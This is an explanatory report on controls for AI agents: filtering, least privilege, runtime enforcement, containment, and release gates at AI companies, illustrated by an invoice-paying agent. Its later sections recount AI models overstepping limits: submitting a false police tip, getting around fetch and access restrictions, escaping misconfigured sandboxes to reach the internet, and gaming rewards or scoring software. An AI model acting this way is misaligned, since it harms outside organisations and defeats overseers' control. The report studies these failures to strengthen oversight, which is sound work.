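The strongest safeguard of this kind that O'Brien and colleagues tried was circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while trying to leave other processing alone. It quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles. Unlike filtering, however, it kept models from answering dangerous questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining the two methods gave the best protection against most attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents containing the answers.

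### Few permissions and isolated execution

Controls in the architecture don't depend on the model's knowledge or goals. Under least privilege, the invoice agent's credentials might let it read purchase orders and request payments, but not edit supplier records. With isolated execution, the agent runs in an environment whose only outside connection is the payment connector. If a forged invoice caused the agent to run malicious code, the code couldn't reach the rest of the wholesaler's network.

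A developer can also isolate information. One model could read the email and pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. A separate program would then look up the supplier's bank account and request the payment. A hidden instruction to pay another account would not reach that program, because none of the three fields can carry an account number.

These limits don't prevent an agent from causing harm through the actions it is allowed to take. It could still pay a real supplier twice or misread 400 euros as 4,000. Catching such mistakes requires checks while the system runs. Withholding a payment tool also doesn't stop a model from writing harmful text.

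These limits remain in place when the model is retrained or replaced, but adding tools can let the agent get around them. Suppose the wholesaler gives its agent a web browser to download invoices from suppliers' websites. If an employee has saved the bank password in that browser, the agent can now log in to the bank and add a payee, even though its developer never gave it a tool for that. A limit on the account itself, such as a bank login for the agent that can't add payees, would still hold unless someone had saved a more powerful login in the browser.

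Isolation can also fail because of a simple setup mistake. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a UK test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The agent developer should therefore try to reach forbidden addresses from inside the environment, and the wholesaler should repeat the test after installing the agent on its own systems.

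### Which controls survive in closed and open-weight models

The same control can do well with a closed model and poorly with an open one, because the next party can change different things.

| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Survives a new system prompt; documents and search tools can supply the missing facts | Survives ordinary fine-tuning; the price of deliberate retraining is uncertain |
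| Safety signals in pretraining | Survive best if the developer also controls inference | Learned tendencies may survive some fine-tuning; users can leave out SafeBeam |
| Safety training afterwards | Vulnerable to crafted text and to any fine-tuning service; the developer can repair it | Removable with little effort; repairs don't reach existing copies |
| Few permissions and isolation | Survive changes to the model; the deployer can undo them with new tools or accounts | The same for a deployer who keeps the agent's software; absent if someone runs the weights without it |

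The last row depends on whom the control is meant to stop. If the wholesaler uses an open-weight model honestly, its payment limits work as well against forged invoices as they would with a closed model. But those limits don't stop a criminal who downloads the same weights and builds a different agent. The only embedded controls that still apply there are the ones in the weights, so filtering matters more to developers of open models, even though it is far from reliable.

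A rule in the system prompt, such as the ban on changing suppliers' bank details, is the weakest control because anyone able to edit the prompt can delete it. It may still prevent honest mistakes, so there is little reason to leave it out.

A weak control can pass the survival test because it has little protection to lose. For example, Moonshot's released model would still be good at hacking even if no amount of fine-tuning could restore the missing 9.5 points. The company first has to show that the control prevents enough harm, and then that the protection lasts.

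### Legitimate uses that a limit removes

Built-in limits also affect people who would have used the missing ability safely. A security team wants to know whether an attacker could exploit its software, and a vaccine laboratory needs a model that understands viruses. Either could have strict access rules and trained staff, but the developer set the limits before knowing they existed. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of this conflict, because the skill that makes a model commercially valuable can also help with cyberattacks. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review, but the limits presumably make the released model a little worse at this.

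The developer's judgement may also be wrong or self-serving. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that techniques for filtering out dangerous material could equally suppress information that someone finds inconvenient. A user may never notice, because the model has no record of what it didn't learn. Publishing the filter's criteria would help outsiders check them, but a detailed list of the dangerous material it removes could help an attacker.

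With closed models, a developer can avoid much of this drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could create the second model fairly efficiently by teaching the filtered model the missing material instead of training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option that makes use of filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use facts it reads in a prompt. The developer could connect the model to a restricted database only when a trusted customer is using it. The vaccine laboratory would then get the virology it needs without the developer making it available to everyone.

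Neither option works well for open weights. If a laboratory can restore the missing knowledge with public data and a few hours of fine-tuning, so can an attacker. The laboratory needs something the attacker lacks, such as a private dataset. A developer of open models therefore has to decide whether preventing the harm justifies the loss to every legitimate user. The case for removal is strongest when a single misuse could kill many people and few users need the knowledge. It is much weaker for ordinary programming skills, because the loss would be large and, judging by Moonshot's results, removing the most obviously dangerous data may not help much.

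The objection is weakest against limits on an agent's permissions, because the deployer can lift them selectively. If the wholesaler wants its agent to add new suppliers, it can grant that permission, perhaps with a phone call to confirm each account, but a forger sending invoices from outside can't. The agent developer can therefore start with very few permissions with little downside, provided each one is easy to add separately. If the only choices are "read invoices" and "full access", a busy wholesaler will probably choose full access.

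## Enforcement while the system runs

Even with few permissions, the invoice agent can make a wrong payment to a real supplier. Checking each payment when the agent requests it can catch some of these mistakes, because the amount, the recipient and the supplier's payment history are available by then.

### One payment from proposal to effect

Suppose a packaging supplier emails the wholesaler an invoice for 6,200 euros. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and proposes a payment. So far, this proposal is only a request that names a supplier, a bank account, an invoice number, an amount and a date.

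The connector, which links the agent to the bank, compares the request with a written policy and reaches one of four decisions.

| Decision | Example | What the connector does |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 800 euros to a known supplier, matching an order | Sends the payment |
| Alter | The same payment, three weeks before it is due | Schedules it for the due date |
| Hold | 6,200 euros, which is above the 5,000-euro limit | Waits for a member of staff |
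| Refuse | The bank account differs from the one on file | Sends nothing and returns an error to the agent |

The connector therefore holds the packaging supplier's payment. An employee compares the invoice with the order and approves it, then the connector sends and logs the payment. If the employee learns an hour later that the boxes never arrived, the wholesaler may still be able to cancel the payment. Once the bank has moved the money, the wholesaler has to ask the supplier to return it.

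An approval should cover only the exact payment the employee saw, so a change to the amount or account should require a new approval. Each payment needs a unique reference, or the connector might pay twice when it retries after a network failure. The log should also include refused requests, because ten refused payments to the same unknown account in one morning are a useful warning.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, describe open-source software that makes this kind of decision for agents on a user's own computer. It can allow a request, refuse it or ask a person. It works through its rules in a fixed order:

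1. Refuse anything on a list of actions that are always unsafe.
2. If the agent is in read-only mode, refuse any action that would change something.
3. Refuse anything that the restrictions for this particular run forbid.
4. Follow the first matching rule from the host, which is the application that contains the agent. If there is none, follow the first matching rule for the agent's current mode.
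5. If no rule matches, ask a person when the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the action.

The software reaches the host's rules before those in the agent's mode, so a broad permission from the host overrides a stricter rule in the mode. The last step matters even more than this order. The software refuses malformed requests and unknown tools, but it lets a known tool do anything the rules don't mention, unless the tool requires confirmation. That may suit a tool for searching files, but for a tool that moves money, the wholesaler would want the software to refuse anything the rules don't mention.

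### Deciding and blocking

Enforcement needs someone or something to decide whether an action should go ahead, and something that can block it. The employee decides whether the 6,200-euro payment should go ahead, and the connector can block it. For a payment to an unknown account, the connector does both.

A language model can reasonably make some of the decisions. Fixed rules can compare two account numbers but can't determine whether "consulting services, March" is a plausible purchase for a company that sells cardboard. A second model might flag the purchase as implausible and send the connector a request to hold the payment.

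The component that blocks actions should be outside the model. The model reads text from strangers, so a forged invoice that leads it to propose a bad payment could also lead it to approve that payment. Jin and colleagues treat the model as unreliable but not malicious, and they do not count instructions in ordinary language as a security boundary. A simple blocking program is also easier to test because it gives the same result whenever it compares the same two numbers.

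The blocking component also has to be the agent's only route to the bank, which depends on the permissions people chose during design. And it needs a safe default for when the deciding component doesn't respond. If the approval software is offline, the connector should keep holding large payments, even though this will delay payment to some suppliers.

Separating the two components doesn't correct a bad decision, so if the employee approves a forged invoice, the connector will still send the money. Jin and colleagues also assume that the host application and the computer's operating system are sound, and they claim no formal guarantee of safety.

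A company can also check an agent at points other than payment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys checks for each step of an agent's work. Filters can screen what the agent reads, and software can compare its plan with its constraints. Permission checks apply when the agent acts, and they are the last of these checks that can prevent a bad payment, because anomaly detection happens afterwards.

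### MI9 and its six mechanisms

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of an agent's risks appear only while it is running, so safety assurance should move to runtime too. The framework, developed at the bank Barclays, combines six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-Risk Index | Scores the agent's independence to decide how closely to monitor it | Keeping notes on suppliers raises its score |
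| Telemetry | Records goals, plans and memory use as well as tool calls | The log contains the note that led to a payment |
| Continuous authorisation | Reconsiders permissions when the agent's goal changes | The agent loses access to payments while it writes a report |
| Conformance engine | Checks that steps happen in the right order and in time | A transfer needs a manager's approval |
| Drift detection | Compares the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour for the same goal | It starts opening 40 supplier files per invoice instead of one |
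| Graduated containment | Restricts the agent in stages | It can still read invoices but can't pay them |

The index covers autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent retains between tasks). Each has four criteria, scored from 0 to 3, so the highest possible total is 36:

**Agency-Risk Index = sum of the 12 scores ÷ 36**

If the invoice agent scored 5 for autonomy, 1 for adaptability and 6 for continuity, its index would be 12 ÷ 36, or 0.33, which would put it in the second-lowest of four tiers. The index leaves out how much damage the agent could do, so it would score 0.33 whether it controlled a real bank account or a fake one. Wang and colleagues suggest considering the money at risk separately when deciding how to contain an agent.

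The conformance engine tracks each rule with a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states. In the paper's example, a bank transfer changes the state from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the state becomes "accepted". Otherwise the engine reports a violation.

This prevents a bad payment only if something holds the transfer for those 60 seconds. If the engine only observes the transfer, the money may be gone before the violation appears. Wang and colleagues also say that delayed messages can make the engine miss a violation but never report a false one. That is hard to reconcile with this example, because a manager's approval that arrived late would look like a missing approval.

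Google's Gemini models generated the 1,033 scenarios used to evaluate MI9, 362 of which contained no attack. Gemini also produced the monitoring logs and calculated the scores from them. The evaluation compared MI9 with OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, two existing tools for recording software activity, each combined with a program that applies written policies.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
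|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations preceded by a warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected nearly every violation but failed to block about two in five. For an agent that handles money, the blocking rate matters more than the detection rate. Part of the gap between the two may be deliberate, since MI9's mildest response is to monitor the agent more closely while it continues.

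The evaluation is weak evidence about live systems. A language model wrote the logs, so no software had to intercept a real action in time. Wang and colleagues say that MI9 still needs testing in production and against attacks on MI9. MI9 also depends on what the agent's software exposes, and some products expose an agent's actions but not its plans.

### Guardrails on a working research assistant

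Ghosh and colleagues also tested guardrails on the NVIDIA research assistant they had attacked in their sandbox. One experiment covered a few threats in which an attacker plants text to make the assistant put unrelated links or phrases in its report. The researchers added a rule against this to the assistant's instructions for writing the final report.

The average risk score fell by about half, but every threat still succeeded completely at least once. The study did not measure whether the rule also made the reports less useful, for instance by removing links that readers needed. Like any standing instruction, the rule is an embedded control and not enforcement.

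The other experiment used 2,200 harmful user requests, 200 in each of 11 categories such as illegal weapons, harassment and criminal planning. This time the researchers added safety rules to the assistant's earlier steps and a small guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to the last one. A guard model is a separate model that screens text for unsafe content. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 24.0% to 3.7%.

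These overall figures do not separate the effect of the rules from that of the guard model. The remaining 3.7% is less certain than the size of the fall. The researchers considered three language models as judges, but all three agreed only 66% of the time. When the researchers used the guard model as a judge, the measured success rate of attacks without defences was 21% instead of 24%. This three-point difference is small compared with the 20-point fall, but almost as large as the 3.7% that remained.

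The two experiments covered different threats, so they don't show that a guard model works better than written rules. They do support using more than one defence, but Ghosh and colleagues advise against placing defences at every point in a system, which would be expensive and slow. Each defence can also obstruct legitimate work. For example, a guard model can raise false alarms, and a strict step limit can interrupt a long task.

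### From slowing an agent down to shutting it off

When a company detects a problem, its response should match the problem's severity. Khan and colleagues propose a "containment ladder" as part of AGENTSAFE, which might apply to the invoice agent as follows.

| Response, mildest first | Possible reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate of actions | Twice as many payments as usual this morning | At most ten payments an hour |
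| Pause the agent | Two payments for what looks like the same delivery | No further steps until staff restart it |
| Isolate it from sensitive resources | Repeated requests to pay an unknown account | No access to the bank or supplier records |
| Shut it down permanently | Signs that someone has tampered with the agent | The agent can't restart, and staff have to replace it |

A company can act on weak evidence if its response is mild. One unusually busy morning would not justify permanently shutting down a payment agent, but limiting it to ten payments an hour would do little harm if the cause turned out to be a seasonal sale.

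Stopping an agent suddenly can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent stopped halfway through a strategy, which leaves the bank exposed to losses that the next trade would have offset. If the invoice agent is stopped after paying half a batch but before recording the payments, it could pay those suppliers again after a restart.

MI9 has four levels, and two have no equivalent on Khan and colleagues' ladder. One lets the agent finish its current task but not plan a new one. The other moves the agent to an environment where its tools return realistic but fake results. The wholesaler could then see what the agent would have done, though staff would have to pay suppliers in the meantime.

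Khan and colleagues also want companies to promise how quickly and reliably they can stop an agent. They suggest that a hospital might require its software to halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time, which still permits one failure in 1,000 attempts. A 200-millisecond halt would also be too slow to stop the invoice agent's payment if it reaches the bank in 50 milliseconds, though it would prevent the next one.

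After an incident, the agent can often continue in a restricted mode. With read-only access, the invoice agent could keep matching invoices to orders while staff make the payments and investigate.

### When harmful actions are rare

All of these responses depend on detecting harmful actions, which is difficult when almost every action is harmless. Qi and colleagues list monitoring rare events as an open problem in the field.

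Suppose the agent developer's customers together generate one million actions a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A check flags 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 42 people working eight hours a day.

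Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help. A check that flagged all 100 would add five real alarms and remove no false ones. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

Wang and colleagues report a very low false positive rate for MI9, but they calculate it by dividing false alarms by all detections. Calculated that way, the check in this example would have a false positive rate of 99%. Attacks also made up about two-thirds of their scenarios, compared with 1 in 10,000 actions here. A check that does very well in tests where attacks are common can still overwhelm its users with false alarms when attacks are rare.

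Checking fewer actions helps. Suppose only 20,000 of the million actions move money, and these include all 100 harmful ones. Applying the same check only to these 20,000 would produce 95 real alarms and 199 false ones, so about one in three alarms would be real. But the check would miss any harm that doesn't involve moving money.

The developer could also run a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain each day. But the two checks together would miss about 10 harmful actions a day instead of 5. The second check would also eliminate fewer false alarms if both tended to misjudge the same harmless payments.

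### Approval fatigue

People who see 99 false alarms for every real one learn that approving is almost always correct. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described how users who get used to confirmation requests start approving them without looking closely. Microsoft's response proposed asking people only about actions that are uncertain or have larger effects.

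Anthropic also found that experienced users of its agents approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but interrupted the agent more often too. Experienced users may therefore oversee agents differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving each action. This approach suits a coding agent that works on one task for an hour, but it suits the invoice agent less well because nobody can interrupt a payment that takes a second.

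This evidence comes from companies that sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The problem is still plausible, and a deployer can test for it. Khan and colleagues recommend tracking how often an agent's actions go to a person and how often that person overrules the agent. If the wholesaler's staff approve every payment, the agent may be very accurate or the staff may have stopped reading. To find out which, the wholesaler could occasionally add a fake invoice with an obvious error and see whether anyone rejects it.

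The wholesaler can also change which actions need approval. If most invoices exceed 5,000 euros, staff will approve payments all day. It may be safer to raise the limit for suppliers with a long history so staff can focus on new bank details. Ghosh and colleagues recommend giving reviewers short, structured summaries. For payments, these should come from the wholesaler's own records, not from the agent.

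### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Another way to reduce the number of approvals is to start with strict oversight and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue initial prescriptions for acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Physicians oversee the AI in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

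| Patients | What a physician does | Can this stop a prescription in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards | No |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No |

The physician's review is enforcement only in the first stage. Later it becomes a way to identify risks, because the patient may already have the medicine when the physician notices a mistake. At every stage, the AI is limited to a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

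That short list matters because it limits the damage from rare errors. The early approvals are good at finding common errors but can't reliably reveal rare ones. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the upper limit is about 0.6%. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500.

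Reaching the 100th patient is also not evidence of safety unless someone examines what the physicians found. If the company replaced the underlying model, it would make sense to return to the first stage, because the earlier results would have come from a different system.

Utah's experience with another pilot suggests that oversight does not always loosen quickly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers an AI that renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state's professional licensing division and AI policy office replied the next day (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). In June the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

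The wholesaler could copy the acne pilot's stages but improve the second. Staff would approve the first 100 payments individually. After that, the connector would schedule each payment for the next day, and staff would review the list every afternoon. They would no longer have to respond to each request, but they could still cancel a payment before the money left.

### How much assurance can move to runtime

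Wang and colleagues are right that some decisions have to wait until an agent is running, because no one knows beforehand which account it will try to pay. But not all safety work can wait that long.

A guard model adds a short delay to every call, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring would need optimisation in systems that handle many actions. When 600 invoices arrive together at the end of the month, slow checks could make payments late, and staff might be tempted to switch the checks off. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using small guard models and reusing earlier decisions where that is safe.

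Some actions are also irreversible, so detecting them afterwards is not enough. For each tool, the agent developer can ask how long people have to undo its effects. A payment scheduled for tomorrow can be cancelled until then, and a deleted file may be recoverable until the backup expires, but an email to a customer cannot be undone once it is sent. The less time people have, the more the developer needs a check before the action.

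Harm can also build up through many steps that are individually permitted. Suppose a supplier sends a 900-euro invoice every month and a reminder every week, and the agent pays each reminder as if it were a new invoice. Every payment is below the limit and goes to the right account. Checking each payment separately would not catch the error, but a monthly limit for each supplier would. MI9's sequence rules would probably miss it, because they typically cover fewer than ten events and reset when the agent's session ends.

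Finally, a policy can omit a risk that nobody identified. Refusing everything the policy doesn't mention gives some protection, but it blocks legitimate work until staff add exceptions, and it doesn't help when the harm comes from an action the policy allows. Drift detection can flag behaviour that no one wrote a rule for, but only if the behaviour changes. If the agent has paid reminders as invoices since its first week, the software will treat those payments as normal.

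## Enforcement inside AI companies before release

A payment check protects the wholesaler from the day its agent goes live, but enforcement is also needed before release. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems during training or testing.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October, the company described four kinds of unintended behaviour in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026):

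- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

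One of these actions took more than two months to come to light. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved killing, and the model submitted a made-up sighting. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But those instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

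Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police heard about it only on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable", even though the tip had never reached investigators because the website marked it as spam. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

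A release gate couldn't have prevented the false tip, because Anthropic was already selling the model. The missing rule concerned the test.

Anthropic had already found more serious cases, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). On four occasions, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records but overlooked a group of records that contained the fourth incident. It found that incident, which dated from January, in August. It then searched about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing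 else as severe.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most evaluations it only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It has since added a classifier that screens each action during high-risk tests. If the model seems to be trying to escape, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

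### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September 2026, during training, an OpenAI agent working on a search task used a gap in its environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the timings from OpenAI's own report. Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. It took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers.

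So Anthropic was slow to notice the police tip, whereas OpenAI noticed its problem quickly but was slow to stop it. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that should have limited such delays. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the rule requires a training run to stop unless staff establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The September task ran for much longer, so the rule either did not yet cover it or did not work as intended.

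OpenAI had announced that rule because of an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, a research model got around the controls on its internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible, so a gate at release would never have applied to it.

### A system under test can already be at runtime

Testing the invoice agent with a fake mailbox and a fake bank is part of development, but the same test with a real mailbox already counts as runtime because its inputs are live.

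Models sometimes have access to live systems during testing, either by design or by accident. In one deliberate case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

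| Case | What staff intended | What the model could reach |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Live websites | Live websites |
| UK institute's test | A simulated network, plus the internet | The internet |
| Tests by Anthropic's partner | A sealed simulation | The internet |
| OpenAI's September training task | A contained environment | A limited part of the internet |

In the last two rows, runtime began without anyone deciding that it should. A company that starts enforcement on release day would have no protection in any of the four rows. It would be better to start enforcement when the system first connects to anything real, whatever the purpose. The invoice agent, for example, needs its payment limit as soon as an engineer gives it a real bank account, even if only to try one payment.

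Research may need stricter enforcement than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training and may work at a scale no customer has tried. In one case, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models look for ways out of the containment.

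### The four parts of a release gate

Technical controls like these stop individual actions, while a release gate stops a project and needs four parts to do so. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What the project team has to show | Results of tests on the model and its safeguards |
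| Threshold | Which results change the decision | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability |
| Decision-maker | Who can refuse | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Consequence | What a refusal does | The model stays undeployed until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. It first put a model, Astra, at this level on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

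A gate is weak if people can't agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. After the July incident, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) discussed whether the model involved had reached the Critical level. The definition required finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in that breach qualified. A company that wants to continue can use such wording to argue that its model is still below the threshold.

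Gates can apply to individual training environments, the tasks on which models practise, as well as to whole models. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could enter another training run. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

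### Reviews between stages, and a halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI now requires a safety review before its staff use a model, as well as before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, and the review at each move to the next stage has to cover both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
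|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own training to behave as intended, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations use it | The same training, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

The first review matters because internal deployment takes the model out of isolation and may give it access to the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. Before that deployment, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying recorded sessions from its coding agent. For the second review, staff examine the alerts raised during internal use. OpenAI also brings in outside testers before releasing its most capable models.

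A company may have to return a model to an earlier stage even after it has passed a checkpoint. OpenAI, for example, paused internal deployment of a new model after the model got around an approval system through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI has a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's output in running research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher never wrote a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the servers briefly store permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

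The 35 seconds are counted from when the order is given, so a faster switch would have helped little if staff spent most of those two and a half hours in September deciding what to do. It would have helped a great deal if they spent the time looking for a way to stop the task. OpenAI has also addressed the risk of slow decisions, since its software now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

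### Safety cases for release and for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It gives reviewers at a decision gate something specific to challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists three arguments that developers typically use: the model lacks a dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

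Developers often focus their safety arguments on the decision to release a model, and critics say this neglects earlier choices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses its own model, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models and wants earlier access to them, but the July incident supports it.

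An experiment at Anthropic also shows why earlier choices matter. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tampered with the software that scored it. The model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. A safety case based only on tests of the finished model might include this behaviour but not the training choice behind it.

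Finding such a problem early can also greatly reduce the amount of training that has to be redone. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. If it had found the problem just before release, it might have had to discard far more.

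There are still good reasons to focus on deployment. Release exposes a model to many more users, tasks and settings, including people who want it to cause harm. Users will get the final model, and test results from an earlier version may not apply to it. Release is also a single decision that someone can answer for, while training involves thousands of small choices, and requiring a formal argument for each would overwhelm reviewers.

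These reasons justify a thorough safety case at release, but they don't make it sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Tying the documents to a few large decisions, such as continuing a run or giving staff access, would keep the paperwork manageable.

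### What the companies' frameworks promise

Gates can be no firmer than the policies that create them. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for a firm commitment than for a phrase like "we may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance (who decides and who checks).

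| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall without new research.

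In several of the weakest areas, companies lack parts that a gate needs. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which leaves the threshold unclear. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Many frameworks also leave it unclear who has the final say over a pause. No company scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk.

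These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report of test results that its framework had promised. A company can also score well for having a threshold even if it is far too high. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

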